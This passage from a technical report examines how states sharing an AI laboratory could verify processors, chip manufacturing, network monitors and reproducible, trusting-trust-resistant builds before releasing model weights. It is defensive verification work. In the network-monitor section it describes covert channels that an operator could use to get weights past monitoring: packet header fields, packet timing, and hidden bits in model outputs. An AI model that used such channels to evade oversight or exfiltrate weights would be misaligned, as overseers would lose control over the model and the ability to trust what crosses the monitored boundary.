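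*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler method, in which an organisation reads the unique identifier of each processor it owns and signs a certificate containing it. The verifier runs its normal attestation and then checks that the identifier in the report matches the one in the certificate. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel processors. The method also works with AMD's attestation format and, in emulation, with Arm's. If the organisation sells a machine or suspects tampering, it can withdraw the certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

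Commercial versions are appearing too. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, by Intel engineers Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Flashbots reports that Google has opened a public registry where anyone can check whether a processor's identifier belongs to Google's cloud.

All of these rely on the owner being honest. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, but A can reach every machine in its data centre. If A signed the certificates, it would be vouching for itself. The members could sign them jointly after inspecting the servers, but that would show that A is using the inspected machine, not that A hasn't tampered with it. Joint signing also wouldn't protect against B's company, which could put the inspected chip's identifier in a certificate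 for a false key.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper by Rezabek and colleagues, is closer to what the laboratory needs. Its members are independent organisations that keep a shared registry linking processors to physical locations. They can witness a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must vote to add the machine to the registry. Sakurai considers this expensive, a fair objection for a cloud company with a large fleet. Five governments with a handful of servers could easily afford it and could station witnesses permanently.

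### Open and jointly designed chips

The members could reduce their dependence on B's company by using a design that anyone can examine. Aarne and Petrie suggest building on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for the part of a chip that holds its root keys and checks its firmware. They expect commercial chips to fall short of what a treaty would need, because manufacturers rush new products to market and buyers can rarely judge how secure those products are. Security features are also often closely tied to the rest of a proprietary chip, which makes them hard for another manufacturer to copy.

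An open design could also change who certifies the keys. The members could generate each device's key together at the factory and sign it with a root key they hold jointly. B's company would then make the chip but could not certify a fake one.

A published design may still contain a deliberate weakness that reviewers miss. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. They suggest designing the most sensitive parts from scratch in a joint project where each participant must justify its choices. They think this matters most for the tamper-resistant enclosure, since engineers have better methods for proving software and chip logic correct than for proving that a physical barrier works.

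Jointly designing AI accelerators would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in protections would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Devices added to existing accelerators could arrive sooner, but they might be easier for an attacker to disconnect. The gate needs only a small, ordinary processor, so the members could build a trustworthy gate well before they had trustworthy accelerators for D.

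Even if the design is perfect, C cannot be sure what the factory made. According to Baker and colleagues, comparing a scanned chip with its published design is an unsolved research problem.

### Two processors from rival blocs

Aarne and Petrie propose overlapping components, where a device has two security processors that follow the same specification, one from each bloc. The device locks itself if their outputs differ. If B's company planted a flaw that made its processor accept one signature instead of four, the other processor would reject the request and the gate would stay closed.

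The laboratory would need a second manufacturer outside B, and because C, D and E have no chip industry, they might have to buy from a non-member. The members would also have to trust whatever compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing it inside several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They say that an increase in overhead from, for example, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost need not be fatal to the plan. For a few gate servers, the expense would be trivial.

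Comparing the two processors' outputs protects the gate's decisions better than its secrets, because a compromised processor could produce matching outputs every time and still leak the decryption key another way. To guard against this, the members could encrypt the weights twice with different keys and give each processor only one key. The machine in D would still need both keys to run the model, so it would need its own protection.

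The arrangement also lets each manufacturer lock the gate by making its processor disagree on purpose. If the shared specification contains an error, two processors that follow it faithfully will make the same mistake.

Each bloc could also make the enclosures that protect the other's chips, since each would want to build enclosures that its rival can't open. Aarne and Petrie advise against doing the same with the security processor, because the bloc that makes it could use a hidden flaw to restrict the other's chips.

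### Inspecting production

Factories need oversight whichever design the members choose. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking manufacturing equipment to the agreed design, so that an international representative must authorise any change. Representatives of each bloc would watch production on site, and someone other than the manufacturer would test the chips. Buyers would receive a random mix of devices, so that an attacker who corrupted one batch couldn't arrange to buy it.

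Inspectors would also take a small random sample, perhaps one device in 1,000, for much more thorough tests, including detailed imaging of some chips. If they sample each device with probability p and the manufacturer has altered n devices, the chance that at least one altered device is in the sample is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.1% of devices are altered and inspectors sample 1,000 at random, the probability that they sample at least one altered device is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Aarne and Petrie give the same figure, but in a footnote they mislabel the formula as the probability of sampling no altered devices, which is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

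| Altered devices | Chance that at least one is sampled |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Sampling at this rate is useful against a state that needs thousands of altered chips for a secret training run. It gives the gate almost no protection, because B's company would need to alter only the few chips that go into it.

The members can do much better by ordering more chips than they need. Suppose they buy 100, choose five at random for the gate's servers and take the other 95 apart to inspect them. If the company altered one chip, that chip has a 5% chance of going into use. If it altered two, the chance that both escape inspection is (5/100) × (4/99), or about 0.2%. The company must not be able to predict or influence the choice.

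These calculations assume that inspectors recognise an altered chip when they examine it. If the company is confident that they won't, it can alter all 100. Until someone finds a way to match a chip to its design, sampling can achieve at most 63% in Aarne and Petrie's example.

### A monitor with no shared processor

Cankaya and colleagues designed a network monitor, the Secure Gateway Device, to avoid a shared trusted chip. It sits on the cables between an AI data centre and the outside world, and gives an inspector hashes of the traffic without revealing the traffic. In the laboratory, A would operate the data centre and C could be the inspector.

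Before data leaves, the device removes places where A could hide a message. Network packets have header fields that can hold almost any number, so the device overwrites them with random values. A and C produce these values together. Each commits to a secret number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result. Packet timing can also carry a message, so the device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

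A processor then hashes the packets' contents and sends the hashes to C through an optical fibre. A passive splitter on the fibre divides the light so that A receives an identical copy. A can confirm that C receives the correct hashes and nothing else, but can't use the splitter to interfere with C's copy. Similar splitters elsewhere let each side check the other's equipment. Both sides rely on the physics of the splitters, which contain no processors that could be compromised.

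A has to store the original data. C can later pick any hash and require A to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to C. By the same arithmetic as for factory sampling, if A has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

The device can verify that A's declared records match the traffic that crossed the monitored cables. If the weights left through one of those cables, A would have to explain the data or fail a challenge. C would have this evidence even if A had compromised every processor in the data centre. But the device records traffic without checking whether it is allowed, so C might discover the theft only after the weights were gone. The device also doesn't hold keys or count signatures, so the laboratory would still need its gate.

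It doesn't show what computations ran inside the data centre or whether they complied with the agreement. Other methods must establish that by replaying the recorded work. It also can't detect data that leaves by another route, such as a radio signal, the power lines or a disk someone carries out. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone else guards the building.

The largest remaining gap in the monitored traffic is the AI model's own output. Because of small numerical differences between runs, a replay can't always reproduce an answer exactly, and an operator can hide information in that margin. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the margin can hide about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). For a cluster of 200,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This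 is a worst case in which A controls all the outputs and the cluster runs at full capacity. More exact replay would reduce this hidden capacity, and some recent AI software already gives identical results on identical hardware.

The device is only a design so far. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, and they want security specialists to attack it before anyone relies on it.

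## Getting the same program from the same source code

Attestation gives C a hash, but C can't recover the program from the hash. If A supplies both the gate and its reference value, a match shows only that A is running the program A chose, and that program might copy the weights to another server. C has to calculate the reference value itself from source code that its own experts have read.

According to *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves*, by the security company Trail of Bits, users who can't repeat a build must either trust someone who vouches for the program or audit the compiled version, which is slow and difficult. Trail of Bits found that hardly anyone repeats the builds, even for programs meant to protect users from the programs' operators. Most users trust the author instead, but C can't do that because the author may be A.

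### What counts as reproducible

A build has three inputs:

program = build(source, tools, instructions)

In a reproducible build, the same inputs always produce the same program, bit for bit. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (Nanni, Malka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from rebuildability, which requires only that the build produces a program. Rebuildability isn't enough for C, because even a harmless difference changes the hash.

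"Tools" covers everything in the build environment that can affect the result, including the compiler, the libraries and the operating system's settings. The members have to write all of it down, or honest states may get different hashes. They could avoid this by copying A's entire build machine, but C would then have to trust whatever A had installed on it. Matching hashes also don't rule out a malicious compiler that every state shares.

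### Why honest builds differ

| Cause | How it changes the program | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build copies in the current date or the files' modification times | Use a fixed date |
| File order | The computer lists files in no particular order, and the build packs them that way | Sort the files first |
| Paths | The compiler records the name of the folder it ran in | Build in an agreed folder, or remove the name |
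| Parallelism | Several tasks run at once, and the build saves results in the order they finish | Sort the results, or run one task at a time |
| Randomness | A tool generates a random serial number or identifier | Fix the random seed, or change the tool |
| Tool versions | Two compiler versions translate the same code differently | Specify every tool by its hash |
| Embedded signatures | Only the publisher has the key that signs the finished file | Compare the files without their signatures |

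Some of these differences are hard to predict. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that tracks them down in open-source software, reported that a new version of the GNOME desktop's clock app had stopped building reproducibly because its sound files contained changing serial numbers. A developer fixed it by switching to a different audio converter. In July the project catalogued a font tool whose output depends on the computer's time zone. The project says it also maintains disorderfs, a file system that returns files in an unusual order so that developers can find this kind of problem before their users do.

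A different library version can also change the resulting program. When Nanni and colleagues rebuilt the note-taking app Joplin, the result contained extra code, probably because the build had fetched a different version of a compression library. The members should therefore specify the exact version of every library the gate uses, including the libraries that those libraries use.

### A build date that changes the hash

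Nanni and colleagues give an example from F-Droid, an app store that compiles open-source Android apps itself. The build process for a Bible app wrote the date and time into the program. One copy contained 2 May 2021 at 10:49:23 and another 30 May 2021 at 12:00:25.

The toy hash from the measured boot example, which keeps the remainder after division by 97, shows the effect. Here it starts at 00 and processes the program two digits at a time. Suppose the gate consists of the code 52 and 18, followed by the day of the month when the build ran, and then the code 73.

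| Part of the program | A builds on 2 May | C builds on 30 May | C repeats the build with the day fixed at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: 52 | 0052 → 52 | 0052 → 52 | 0052 → 52 |
| Code: 18 | 5218 → 77 | 5218 → 77 | 5218 → 77 |
| Day of the month | 7702 → 39 | 7730 → 67 | 7702 → 39 |
| Code: 73 | 3973 → 93 | 6773 → 80 | 3973 → 93 |

A and C used the same source code and tools, but A got 93 and C got 80. C can't tell from the numbers whether a date or a backdoor caused the difference. Once C fixes the day, it also gets 93.

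Many build tools read the fixed date from a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which counts seconds from the start of 1970. The date of the last change to the source code is a sensible choice, since C can look it up without asking A when it ran the build. Changing the computer's clock instead is less reliable, because even a small difference in speed between two machines can then change the recorded times (Keshani, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026, *AROMA+*).

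### From source code to a predicted measurement

The hash of the compiled gate usually isn't the value in an attestation report, so C also has to work out what the processor will measure.

This is simplest with Intel's SGX, which protects a single program called an enclave. Intel calls the measurement of the enclave's initial memory MRENCLAVE. C can build the enclave, calculate MRENCLAVE from the file and compare it with the value in the report. The calculation leaves out the author's signature, so C doesn't need the author's private key.

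The messaging app Signal uses an enclave to find which of a user's contacts are also on Signal. The expected MRENCLAVE is stored in the app, so Signal has to update the app whenever the enclave changes. Signal publishes the source code and says that anyone can reproduce the build. Trail of Bits tried to reproduce an early version, which Signal archived in 2023, but both sets of build instructions failed. The build identified Debian packages by version number instead of by hash, and it downloaded other software without checking hashes. The next version still installed packages over the network.

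MobileCoin, a cryptocurrency, supplied a ready-made build environment of several hundred megabytes. Trail of Bits thought rebuilding this environment from its instructions would probably give a different hash, so users had to accept MobileCoin's copy, which was too large to audit easily. Intel's build process for its own enclaves, including the one that signs attestation reports, similarly relied on a precompiled installer, which it downloaded without checking the hash.

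Trail of Bits recommends Nix, a package manager that labels each package with a hash of everything that went into it and isolates builds from the rest of the computer. Trail of Bits engineers helped adapt Intel's development kit so that anyone can build an SGX enclave with Nix.

Intel's newer system, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, so C has to predict measurements for the firmware, the kernel and the virtual hardware as well as the gate. The processor keeps these measurements in several registers, whose contents depend on how the machine starts. For example, the contents described in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* differ from those in *computing measurements* from Dstack, which is software for running applications in protected virtual machines.

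| Register | Google Cloud | Dstack |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR0 | Firmware configuration | Virtual hardware |
| RTMR1 | Boot loader | Kernel |
| RTMR2 | Kernel and its start-up options | Start-up options and a small initial file system |
| RTMR3 | Whatever the user chooses | Application settings, certificates and later events |

None of the first four registers directly covers the main disk, where the gate would normally be, but a hash tree solves this. A guide by the developer falicitas describes a tool that cuts a disk image into blocks of 4,096 bytes, hashes each block, and combines the hashes in layers until one "root hash" remains. The root hash goes into the kernel's start-up options, which the machine measures. The tool also mixes in a value called a salt, and the image has an identifier, so the members must use fixed values for both.

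C could then predict the gate's measurements in five steps:

1. Obtain the approved source code and every library it needs, and check their hashes.
2. Compile the gate, the kernel and the virtual firmware with the agreed tools.
3. Put the gate and its settings in a read-only disk image with sorted files and fixed dates.
4. Calculate the image's root hash and add it to the kernel's start-up options.
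5. Calculate the registers from these files and the virtual machine's hardware configuration.

Software already exists for the later steps. Cocoon is a network for confidential AI computing. Its *TDX and Guest Images* reports that it builds its Debian disk image with mkosi, which produces the firmware, kernel and disk with predictable hashes. For the fifth step, virtee's *tdx-measure* calculates the expected register values from the image files and a description of the machine. Its developers have validated it for one version of Ubuntu Linux, so the members would need to test it on their own configuration.

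The same version of the software can have more than one correct measurement. In Dstack, the measurement also depends on the number of accelerators, the layout of memory addresses and the version of the program that simulates the hardware. A would have to declare its configuration so that C could recalculate the registers and decide whether the configuration was acceptable. C couldn't just look up a number that the members had published with the source code.

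The TDX module, the Intel software that manages protected virtual machines, runs beneath the virtual machine. Intel's *tdx-module* repository contains the module's source code and instructions for reproducing the official version exactly. When the server starts the module, a loader measures it, checks the measurement against the module's signature and records the module's identity in the processor, as Intel's *tdx loader* documentation explains. C can therefore check this layer too. But the processor accepts only modules that Intel has signed, so the members couldn't repair a flaw in the module without Intel's help.

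### How often builds match

In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, must ship reproducible packages. Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the next release if nobody can reproduce them, and blocks updates that make an existing package unreproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions. According to It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*, 98.29% of the packages that work on any type of processor were reproducible at the time (23,731 succeeded and 414 failed).

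A separate stress test builds each package under deliberately different conditions. On ordinary PC processors, Reproducible Builds lists 36,485 packages of the next release (95.4%) as reproducible and 1,256 (3.3%) as not. Most of the rest failed to build. Paul Gevers (2026) of the release team explained that the official check instead recreates the recorded build environment, because users want to know whether someone can reproduce the files they install. The laboratory needs the official kind of check to approve a release, but a stress test would help its developers find problems earlier.

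Other projects that aimed for reproducibility have had similar results. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that SUSE made 99.5% of 3,319 source packages reproducible for its business version of Linux. Nix has exceeded 90% reproducibility across more than 80,000 packages.

Reproducibility rates are far lower where developers never planned for reproducible builds. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) ran two automatic rebuilding tools, macaron and oss-rebuild, on recent releases of popular Python packages. They excluded packages with precompiled parts, which are harder to reproduce. Keshani and colleagues sampled one random version of every project on Maven Central, the main public collection of Java libraries. Oreofe Solarin of Case Western Reserve University tested 2,000 code repositories that use Docker, which packages a program together with its environment. The last column below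 combines each study's two rates.

| Software | Versions tested | Rebuilt | Identical, of those rebuilt | Identical, of all tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Droid apps that had matched before | 18,904 | 83.7% | 94% | 79% |
| Python, with macaron | 10,449 | 68.0% | 15.4% | 10% |
| Python, with oss-rebuild | 10,449 | 56.5% | 19.1% | 11% |
| Java libraries on Maven Central | about 480,000 | 32% judged feasible | 12% | 4% |
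| Docker images | 2,000 | 56% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

These rates partly reflect missing records. The Python tools had to work out after the fact which source code each release came from, and 42% of macaron's unsuccessful rebuilds failed because it couldn't find that code. In one case macaron chose the wrong commit (a saved state of the source code) and built version 1.5.1 of a package instead of 1.5.2. The laboratory can avoid this by approving an exact commit hash. Version labels are less safe because a developer can move them to different code.

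Simple settings would also help. Keshani and colleagues found that only 9,603 of about 480,000 Java projects used the setting that keeps the build date constant. Docker images are harder to correct. Even after Solarin changed the build configuration, 78.7% of the images that could be built still didn't match.

Python matters to the laboratory because so much AI software uses it. Cannon (2026) notes in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that Python's main package index still has no defined way to perform reproducible builds, though he thinks it could add one without extra work for package publishers. For now, the gate's developers would do better to avoid Python packages and start from Debian or Nix.

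Dietrich and White propose a looser test, using software that removes harmless differences before comparing packages. Many of the mismatched Python packages differ only in details such as the recorded version of the build tool. Among rebuilds that started from the right source code, the software accepted 60.2% of macaron's and 78.9% of oss-rebuild's as equivalent. This is useful for screening thousands of packages, but C would have to trust the software's rules about what is harmless. Dietrich and White also had to add a defence against attackers who disguise a malicious package as an equivalent one. For a program as small as the gate, it is better to remove the causes of the differences and require an exact match.

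### Builds that stop working with age

All the F-Droid apps in the table had matched at some point between September 2018 and February 2026. To give them a fair chance, Nanni and colleagues recreated four generations of F-Droid's build machine and chose one for each app based on its publication date. About one in six apps still failed to build. Missing dependencies, such as libraries no longer available online, caused 76% of the failures, and missing source code caused another 10%.

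Older apps failed more often. Only about half of the reproducible apps from five years earlier could still be tested. But age made little difference to the apps that did build, and 94% of them still matched. The main problem was keeping the software needed to build the apps. Nix keeps much better records of this software, and in an earlier study, more than 99% of its packages could still be rebuilt several years later.

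The laboratory might need to rebuild an old version if the members came to suspect that A had exploited it years earlier, or if a new member wanted to check a gate that had been running for a decade. If the ingredients were gone, A could blame a failed rebuild on age, and nobody could disprove it.

Nanni and colleagues recommend archiving all the source code a build needs and recording its exact environment. A treaty that lasts decades needs a somewhat larger archive:

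- the source code of the gate and of every library it uses, directly or indirectly
- the compilers and other build tools, both as source code and as working programs
- a complete image of the build machine, and instructions for recreating it
- the build instructions, fixed dates, hardware configurations and predicted measurements for each version
- the software that compares builds and checks attestation reports, with the chip maker's certificates

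The comparison software belongs on the list because it also ages. F-Droid appears to have retested its whole collection in 2021, and every app from before 2018 failed. Nanni and colleagues suspect that an update to the testing tools was part of the cause. When they used old tools themselves, they ran into expired security certificates, and the current F-Droid server program wouldn't run on the oldest build machine.

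Each state should keep its own copy of the archive, and the build should work without an internet connection. They could test this once a year by disconnecting a computer from the network and rebuilding every version from the archive. They would also need to move the build machine to new hardware while the old hardware still works, so that they can run both and compare the results. Storage would be a minor expense, since Dietrich and White's whole experiment, with more than 10,000 Python releases, took up about 1.8 terabytes.

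### Firmware without source code

C can't rebuild everything beneath the gate. Processor makers distribute microcode, which controls how a processor carries out its instructions, only in compiled form. Nvidia does the same with much of the firmware for its accelerators. C can record the hashes of these files but can't reproduce the files from source code.

Publishing the source isn't always enough. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) contrasts Intel's TDX module, which has extensive documentation and reproducible builds, with AMD's SEV firmware, which was open source but lacked even basic documentation.

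B's chip maker could disclose its firmware under escrow by depositing the source code, tools and instructions in a secure facility. Inspectors from each state would read the code there, compile it on their own machines and sign a statement of the resulting hash. Reading the code would not be enough to show that the chips run it. The framework paper notes that a published audit of Amazon's Nitro system gave no technical guarantee that the designs the auditors examined were the ones in Amazon's data centres. The company might still object that inspectors could leak its trade secrets, or that their governments could exploit any flaws they found.

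A new technique might reduce the number of people who need access. Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology run a compiler inside a system that produces a cryptographic proof that the claimed compiler made the program from the claimed source. Anyone who trusts the proof system could check the result without repeating the build. Someone would still have to read the source code to decide whether it is safe.

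The members could also replace closed firmware with an open version. This already works for some devices. OpenWrt, an open-source system for internet routers, has a public page showing the results of independent attempts to rebuild its firmware. Server processors and AI accelerators are harder because they generally accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so the members would need the manufacturer's cooperation or a different chip.

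Otherwise they have to accept a hash without source code. This still offers some protection if the part of the chip that takes the measurement reports it correctly. The members could check that the gate's firmware has the same hash as the firmware in ordinary commercial servers, which would stop the company from giving the gate a special version. They could also run the firmware in isolation and watch what it does, much as Apple lets outside researchers do with software from its private AI cloud. Neither check would reliably find a backdoor that is present in every copy and triggered by a secret command.

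The risk is greater for the machine in D than for the gate, because D's accelerators handle the decrypted weights and run more closed firmware. Escrow would therefore be most valuable for the accelerators. But the laboratory's orders may be too small to persuade a chip maker to open its source code, so B's government would probably have to require the chip maker to do so under the treaty.

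## Compromised compilers and build machines

Five matching rebuilds of the gate prove little if all five states used the same tampered compiler. That compiler could add a hidden rule to every gate it compiles, and the hashes would still match.

It isn't enough for C to read the compiler's source code and build a new compiler from it, for reasons that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in 1984.

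### Thompson's argument

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need an older compiled version to build a new one. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) pointed out that a compiled version can pass on information that is no longer in the source code. His harmless example was the vertical tab, a character with code number 11 that programmers write as \v. To add this symbol to a compiler, a programmer puts the number 11 in its source code and compiles it once. The programmer can then replace the number with \v, because the compiled version already translates \v to 11 and will build that translation into the next version.

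A backdoor can survive in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler so that it made the Unix login program accept an extra password he knew, and inserted both alterations into any new compiler it compiled. He could then delete every trace from the source code, and anyone who compiled the clean source with the tampered compiler would get another tampered compiler. He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user of untrusted programs, and that he could have tampered with any other program that handles programs, or even a processor's microcode.

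Thompson credited the idea to a US Air Force review of an earlier operating system. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

The attack can also be carried out through a tool other than a compiler. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary tool that removes unneeded information from finished programs. NixOS, a version of Linux based on Nix, uses twenty or so ready-made programs to build everything else, and they tampered with the copy of the tool among those programs. The change survived every rebuild of the tool from clean source code. It also spread to 3,790 of the 3,791 programs that they could run from the command line in a graphical installer, and no functional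 test failed. Nix is otherwise a good choice for building the gate, but the members would need to replace or check those starting programs.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler first presented his test for such tampering in 2005, building on a suggestion Henry Spencer posted in 1998. Suppose A supplies a compiler, P, and its source code, S. C wants to know whether P contains anything that S doesn't, so it obtains a second compiler, T, from somewhere else. In the steps below, c(S, P) means the program that results when P compiles S.

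1. Compile S with P. The result should be P again. A tampered compiler can pass this check, which only establishes that the build is repeatable.
2. Compile S with T. Call the result Q, so Q = c(S, T). Q will normally differ from P bit for bit, because T translates the same source into different instructions.
3. Compile S again, this time with Q. Call the result R, so R = c(S, Q).
4. Compare R with P.

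If S is the true source of P, then P and Q are both translations of S. They may run at different speeds, but they should give the same output for the same input. P turns S into P, so Q should also turn S into P. C never runs P in steps 2 and 3, so hidden code in P cannot copy itself into R.

| Result | If P is honest | If P contains hidden code |
|---|---|---|
| c(S, P) | P | P, including the hidden code |
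| Q = c(S, T) | A compiler that behaves like P | A compiler without the hidden code |
| R = c(S, Q) | Identical to P | Different from P |

The test rests on four assumptions:

- T, the comparison program and the machines C uses don't contain the same hidden code as P.
- T gives the language features used in S the same meaning as P does.
- C uses the same settings in steps 1 and 3, wherever they affect the output.
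- The compiler is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result.

Under these assumptions, a match proves that P corresponds to S. S could still contain a backdoor, but auditors might find it by reading S. The result applies only to the copy of P that C tested, so C must also check that the states building the gate use a compiler with the same hash.

A mismatch doesn't prove that A cheated. Wheeler demonstrated the method on tcc, a small compiler for the C language, with the widely used compiler GCC as T. The first attempt produced a mismatch although nobody had tampered with anything. The causes were a bug in how tcc handled certain small numbers and two unused bytes that tcc never set, whose contents varied. After Wheeler fixed both, the files matched exactly. C should expect to spend some time on problems like these before it accuses anybody.

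The members would need to repeat the test for every compiler release they use. Otherwise A could add malicious code to the source of version 2 and remove it from the source of version 3. If the members had tested only version 1 and then used version 2 to compile version 3, the compiled version 3 could still contain the malicious code even though its source was clean.

Malka and colleagues point out that replacing only the compiler would also miss the attack on NixOS, because the same tampered tool would process both P and R. Wheeler proposes testing the operating system, libraries and other tools along with the compiler, and rebuilding all of them on a separate system. This takes much more work, but the members can reduce it by keeping the gate's build tools to a minimum.

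### Compilers from rival states

C can even use a compiler with a backdoor as T, as long as that backdoor wouldn't put P's hidden code into R. A false match would require R to contain that code bit for bit.

Suppose C obtains T from F, a state outside the laboratory that is hostile to A and that C trusts even less than it trusts A. If F's compiler inserts a backdoor of its own into Q and R, then R differs from P and the test fails. If R matches P, either P is clean or A and F have the same hidden code in their compilers. C can therefore get good evidence from two compilers it doesn't trust, provided that A and F haven't cooperated and neither has infiltrated the other's compiler.

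After a mismatch, a third compiler can help identify the source of the problem. If compilers from F and B both lead to the same R, and R differs from P, then P is suspect.

Adding compilers is much less useful if they share an origin. Suppose there is a 10% chance that A has planted its backdoor in any given family of compilers. If C repeats the test with five compilers from one family, all five could give the same false match, and the risk is still 10%. With two compilers from unrelated families, the risk falls to 1%, provided A's success with one family makes success with the other no more likely.

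A compiler's origin includes the tools that built it. Wheeler recommends choosing a T that no version of P has ever compiled, even early in T's development, because P could have inserted hidden code then. The seller's nationality is therefore a poor guide to a compiler's origin. Two companies in rival states might both sell modified versions of the same open-source compiler, and engineers from A might have contributed to it.

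An old compiler makes a good T because its developers could hardly have targeted a compiler that didn't exist yet. But C would need the original disks or some other protected copy, since an attacker could have altered a copy downloaded today. C could also write its own compiler. A small state could do this, because the compiler would only have to compile one program and could be extremely slow.

Wheeler suggested that governments run these tests and publish the hashes of the compilers that pass. E could then compare the hashes published by A and F instead of running the tests itself. Matching hashes from two hostile governments give E more reason to trust a compiler than matching hashes from three allies.

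### Building from a few hundred bytes

Diverse double-compiling needs an existing second compiler. Bootstrapping avoids this by starting with a program so small that a person can check every byte, and using it to build a series of more capable tools.

In 2023 the developers of Guix, a package manager and Linux distribution, announced that more than 22,000 of its packages now traced back to a 357-byte program (*The Full-Source Bootstrap*). Guix had previously started from about 250 megabytes of compiled programs that nobody could realistically inspect.

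The tiny program, called hex0, converts each pair of hexadecimal digits into one byte. Its source code is therefore a list of its own bytes with explanatory comments, which is why Guix counts the compiled program as source code. The program is only 714 digits long, so each state could print it on one page and have its own engineers check it against the processor's manual.

hex0 builds a slightly more convenient tool, which builds another, and so on up to a simple compiler called M2-Planet. M2-Planet builds Mes, a small interpreter that comes with its own C compiler. Mes then builds a version of tcc, which leads to an old version of GCC and then to newer ones.

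The work isn't finished. When Guix made its announcement, the first builds still needed a working Linux kernel and a precompiled program of about 25 megabytes to control them. Another project, live-bootstrap, aims to build a complete operating system from minimal seeds, and starts with a tiny kernel of its own. According to its instructions, somebody must still prepare the files using ordinary software, which could be compromised.

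According to Linuxiac's *GNU Guix 1.5 Brings Plasma 6.5, GNOME 46, Rootless Mode, and More*, the January 2026 release added bootstrapped compilers for two more languages and needed less precompiled code. In June, a developer reported in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) building GCC 4.7 from the seeds in two and a half minutes, on both PC and Arm processors. At that speed, each state could repeat the process for every release of the gate.

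Bootstrapping removes the need to trust old compiled programs, but somebody has to audit the source code of every tool in the chain, including the 31 patches that Guix applied to one version of tcc. The members could also use a bootstrapped compiler as T, so that an error in this audit would probably cause a mismatch. Neither method can rule out a processor that alters programs as it runs them, but repeating the work on processors from rival manufacturers would make such tampering harder to hide.

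### SolarWinds and xz

There is no public record of an attack like Thompson's on the scale he feared, but attackers have found simpler ways to exploit the gap between reviewed source code and the finished program. Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems*, blame these attacks on 40 years of limited attention to build integrity.

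In 2020, attackers broke into the build server of SolarWinds, which sold network management software to companies and governments. When the compiler started, their program replaced a source file with a version containing a backdoor. The company's stored source code never changed, as Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) recount in *Attestable builds*, and investigators found the substitution only by examining the build machines. By then SolarWinds had sent the backdoor to its customers in an update.

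An independent rebuild would have caught this, because a clean machine using the same source code would have produced a different program. Customers couldn't rebuild the program because they didn't have the source code, but SolarWinds could have repeated the build on a separate machine. Diverse double-compiling wouldn't have helped, since the compiler itself wasn't compromised.

Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent about three years becoming a trusted maintainer of xz, a compression tool used throughout Linux, and inserting a backdoor that gave an attacker control of affected machines through their remote login service. Enck (2026), in *Securing the Software Supply Chain*, dates the Jia Tan account to 2021 and the discovery of the backdoor to 28 March 2024. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, credits the discovery to the diligence, and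 perhaps luck, of a single developer, Andres Freund.

The attacker disguised the harmful code as test data. The script that activated it was not in the public repository, only in the release archive, a package of files that maintainers prepare for people who compile the software. Such archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so the extra script didn't look suspicious.

Malka argues that reproducible builds could have exposed the backdoor, while Hugenroth and colleagues doubt that the method would have applied, because the results might have differed between machines even without the backdoor. Much depends on which source files are rebuilt. If five states had compiled the same release archive, they could have obtained identical programs, all with the backdoor. Had one of them compiled the repository instead, its program would not have contained the backdoor, and the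 difference would have prompted questions. The laboratory should therefore build the gate only from the approved commit and generate every other file during the build.

This rule would force an attacker to put the activating script in the repository, where reviewers could see it, though they might still overlook it. The auditors should also refuse any file they can't read or regenerate, including test data.

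### Attestable builds

Reproducible builds take considerable effort, and *It's like flossing your teeth* (2023) found that much of the software industry considers them out of reach. Hugenroth and colleagues propose attestable builds as an alternative. A trusted execution environment compiles the program once, and the hardware certifies which source code produced it.

The build environment starts from a public image containing a small observer program and a sandbox. The sandbox downloads the source code and sends its hash to the observer before the build begins. The observer accepts this hash only once, because build instructions can run arbitrary code that could otherwise replace it later. The build then runs inside the sandbox, which reports the hash of the finished program. The hardware signs a report covering the image and both hashes, and the builder publishes it in a transparency log.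 Anyone can check the report without repeating the build.

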